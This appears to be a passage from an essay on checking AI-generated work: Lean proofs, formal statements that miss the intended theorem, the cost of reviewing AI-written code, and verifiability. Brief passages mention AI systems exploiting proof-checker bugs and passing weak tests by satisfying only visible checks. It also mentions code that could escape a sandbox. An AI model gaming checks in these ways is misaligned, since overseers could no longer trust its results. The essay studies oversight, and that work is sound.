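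*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also assumes that the person can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply limits for both. One way to estimate these rates is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, including kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong.

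## Programs and proofs: when a machine does part of the checking

Clinicians who review an AI's audits of medical records will miss some mistakes, even when they read carefully. In mathematics, a computer can now do the part of the checking where people tend to make mistakes. Mathematicians once accepted a proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an algorithm by László Babai stood for 14 months before another mathematician found a serious error in it.

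### What the proof checker Lean does

Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics for a computer to check. A Lean file contains a statement, which is the theorem in formal language, and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

This makes it possible to check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 21 working years to finish it. The Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

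The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner has not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. Users can protect themselves by running a proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner has also written a formally verified checker, which the community used on the Riemann proof.

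### What the machine left to people

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 shows what is left to check after a machine has done part of the checking. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

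According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model independently found a similar one, and both companies published Lean proofs.

OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't cover quite the same theorem as its paper. Leaving out constant factors, both give a running time of 2^(n × f), where f depends on n:

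- in the paper, f = log log n / √(log n)
- in the Lean proof, f = (log log n)² / √(log n)

The second bound is weaker. If n is 2 to the power of a million, f is about 0.02 in the paper and 0.40 in the Lean proof. But both shrink towards zero as n grows, to 0.00004 and 0.0016 when n is 2 to the power of a trillion. Both therefore eventually fall below any fixed c, so the weaker theorem still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can't establish that the theorem it checked is the one people care about, so somebody has to read the statement and check. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

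Anthropic's notes on its own proof, which Novaknown quotes, warn that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic had AI models compare the file with the paper, and kept the file with the statement short so that people could read it.

A correct statement can still fail to give someone what they need. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Complexity theorists wanted to know how the running time grows as problems get arbitrarily large, and the theorem answers that question. But a delivery company that had asked for "a faster algorithm for 3-SAT" to plan its routes would have received a valid proof that didn't help it plan them faster.

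### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, and an AI system asked to disprove it could do so at once.

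A similar mistake got into a formal version of a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set, a set of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct, can be extended to a finite "perfect difference set", in which every possible difference appears exactly once when counting around a circle of v numbers, as on a clock. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved the conjecture by showing that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be extended in this way. They are not Lean experts, so ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the formal proof.

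The existing Lean statement of the conjecture accidentally allowed v to be 0. In Lean, numbers modulo 0 never wrap around, so the statement also allowed infinite sets. Alexeev and Mixon note that every finite Sidon set can be extended to an infinite perfect difference set. People could therefore apparently have mistaken a valid proof of the faulty statement for a proof of the conjecture, which is false.

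Such errors are common enough to need regular correction. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but mistakes still get through. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics.

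One would expect this if real open problems are hard and faulty versions of them are often easy. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and that an AI system can settle half of the faulty ones but only 1% of the correct ones. It will then produce about 30 valid results, and two thirds of them will answer the wrong question even though 96% of the statements were correct. Wentworth's worry about proposers that search for weak spots applies here even though the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

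Sometimes the original problem is unclear too. *Formal Conjectures* describes an Erdős problem that needed several extra conditions, which people discovered only by trying to formalise it. In January 2026 an AI system proved one version of another vague Erdős problem, number 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that participants in an online forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably meant, and that a second AI system was asked to extend the argument to it. The first proof was valid, and it also helped people specify the question, much as grading answers helped the practitioners in Shankar's study discover their criteria.

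It helps if somebody else has written and checked the statement before anyone offers a proof, because the proposer then can't substitute an easier one, even by accident. The Riemann proof used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used one from *Formal Conjectures*.

Without such a statement, readers have to look closely at what a Lean file proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

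Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its very long proof. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

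### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

Lean can also certify a theorem without certifying the written argument that came with it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how researchers noticed a gap in a proof by ChatGPT after another AI system, Aristotle, had finished the Lean version. They were confused until they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had repaired the gap. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, similarly argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow its written proof.

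Neither case casts doubt on the theorem, but someone who wants to learn from the explanation or reuse its method still has to judge the text without Lean.

AI reviewers can miss errors that formalisation exposes. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), several independent AI reviews missed gaps in the argument. The author then had GPT-5.6 Sol formalise the paper, which exposed the gaps on the second day, and the model repaired them. Both checks relied on AI, but the formalisation could not continue past a step that didn't follow.

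Strict checking is needed because few unchecked proposals succeed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and says that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Lean would catch faulty reasoning, but it would still accept a flawless proof of a misread problem.

### Software without a full specification

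A mathematician can usually state a theorem in far fewer lines than it takes to prove it. A full description of what software should do is rarely that short. A login page might have the rule that only people with the right password get in. A program could satisfy that rule and still let an attacker try a million passwords, send reset links to the wrong address, or take a minute to load.

Wentworth's example of the contractor's code has the same problem, since writing a formal specification could take as much work as writing the code. He added that a good security expert would distrust the assumptions behind any proof that the code meets the specification.

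Christiano doesn't think a client needs to go that far. He argued that judging software is easier than writing it if the client can use the program, get a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why, and have the programmer write good tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the right answer, so a set of tests partly specifies the program by example. A client who can't fully describe what a tax program should do can still supply twenty tax returns with known results.

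Wentworth replied that people without expertise don't know which questions to ask. They may check that a program works without asking whether another programmer could understand it or change it later. Tests have a related weakness when the AI system that wrote the program also writes them. If it misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass them.

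Both men describe faults that real software has, but of different kinds. A client who uses a program every day will soon find a button that does nothing, but may never notice a security hole, just as owners of a single-hose air conditioner may never notice the warm air it lets in.

AI could make formal specifications easier to write, but early evidence from students was discouraging. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) studied 16 computer science students at the University of Luxembourg who had spent seven weeks learning the B-method, a formal way of describing what a system may do. The students had up to two hours to turn a plain-English description of a program into a specification. They did one exercise without AI and later a similar one with ChatGPT, and their two instructors graded the results.

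| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (6 students, mostly using GPT-3.5) | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| 2024 (10 students, mostly using GPT-4) | 73.3% | 70.9% |

The scores fell in both years, but the study can't show that ChatGPT caused this because it had no group that did the second exercise without AI. The second exercise may also have been harder, and students had a strong reason to do well in the first, which counted for 30% of their course mark. The researchers had asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's text as they could while putting correctness first.

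Students found ChatGPT more useful for working out which operations the program needed than for writing them formally. Those who relied on it least tended to produce better specifications, perhaps because they knew the method well enough to reject its mistakes. The models are now old, and current ones write long formal proofs. But a client who can't read the notation couldn't tell whether a newer model's specification matches what they meant.

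### What it costs to review AI-written code

Without a full specification, somebody usually has to read at least some of the code. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how this affects experienced programmers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

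Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. That could account for a little over half of the extra time. The rest went to things like writing instructions and waiting for the AI.

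METR's later results, published in February 2026, supersede the slowdown found in its first trial. With newer tools, developers from that trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thought the figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and withheld those where it would help most. Still, developers in the first trial were wrong about whether judging AI code had saved them time, even though they had just done the work, so a team can't rely on its own impression that reviewing is quick.

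Faster code generation also gives people more code to review. Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that human review worked because authors and reviewers worked at similar speeds. A careful programmer writes a few hundred lines a day, while an AI system writes that many in seconds. He expects reviewers who can't keep up to check less carefully and eventually approve everything. He offers no measurements, but the difference in speed is enough to show why keeping up would be difficult.

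Suppose an AI system writes 5,000 lines a day containing 50 bugs, and a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour catches 60% of the bugs in what they read. Reading everything would take twelve and a half hours and catch 30 bugs. In two hours, the reviewer can read 800 lines and catch about five bugs, so the share caught falls from 60% to about 10% even though the reviewer is just as skilled. They could skim all 5,000 lines in the same time, but they would have to read more than six times as fast and would presumably catch fewer bugs per line.

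Monperrus concludes that AI should do the reviewing as well as the writing. AI reviewers can keep up, but several of them can overlook the same mistake, as the reviews that missed gaps in the equidistribution paper show. People could instead review only the parts where a mistake would do the most damage. In the example, if 30 of the 50 bugs were in 800 lines that handle payments and passwords, two hours of reading would catch 18 bugs instead of five. Someone would have to specify in advance which parts matter.

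### Wei's conditions for easy checking

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. He proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. When a task is easy to verify, a program can try many solutions, check each one and learn from the results.

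His conditions describe proofs and programs quite differently:

| Condition | Lean proof of an agreed statement | Program with tests | Program that can only be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | On the tested cases | Often incomplete |
| Fast to check | Usually | Usually | No |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers |
| Check reflects quality | Almost perfectly | As far as the tests go | Depends on the reader |
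| Solutions can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Partly, by tests passed | Depends on the reader |

Wei also gives examples where checking is as hard as solving, or harder. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it's healthy would take years. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it.

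People can make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a programmer with thorough tests doesn't need to read every solution. In both cases somebody has specified beforehand what counts as correct, and that effort is spread over every solution they check. Writing twenty tests for one small program may not be worthwhile, but the same tests could sort a thousand candidate programs.

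The fourth condition is the hardest to confirm. In Wei's Instagram example, a layperson can quickly see whether photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. If training rewards only what the layperson can see, it doesn't teach the system to get the rest right. The system that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests had the same problem.

### Code that nobody can safely run

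Tests and trial use both require running the program. A reviewer may not dare to run code that could contain a trojan or escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in. Leike thought, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that in this case rewriting the code might be easier than judging it.

He refers to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to show that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never deleting a file. Christiano's answer to the halting example partly applies here, since a reviewer can insist on code simple enough to understand. But a hidden flaw is dangerous because the code around it looks simple, so a reviewer can miss it.

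A formal proof offers a way round this. If a program comes with a proof that it never deletes a file, a reviewer can check the proof without running the program. Checking still takes some care. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox before compiling it, because in theory it could have deleted all his files. The reviewer also has to list the harms to rule out, because a program proved never to delete a file may still send a copy to someone else.
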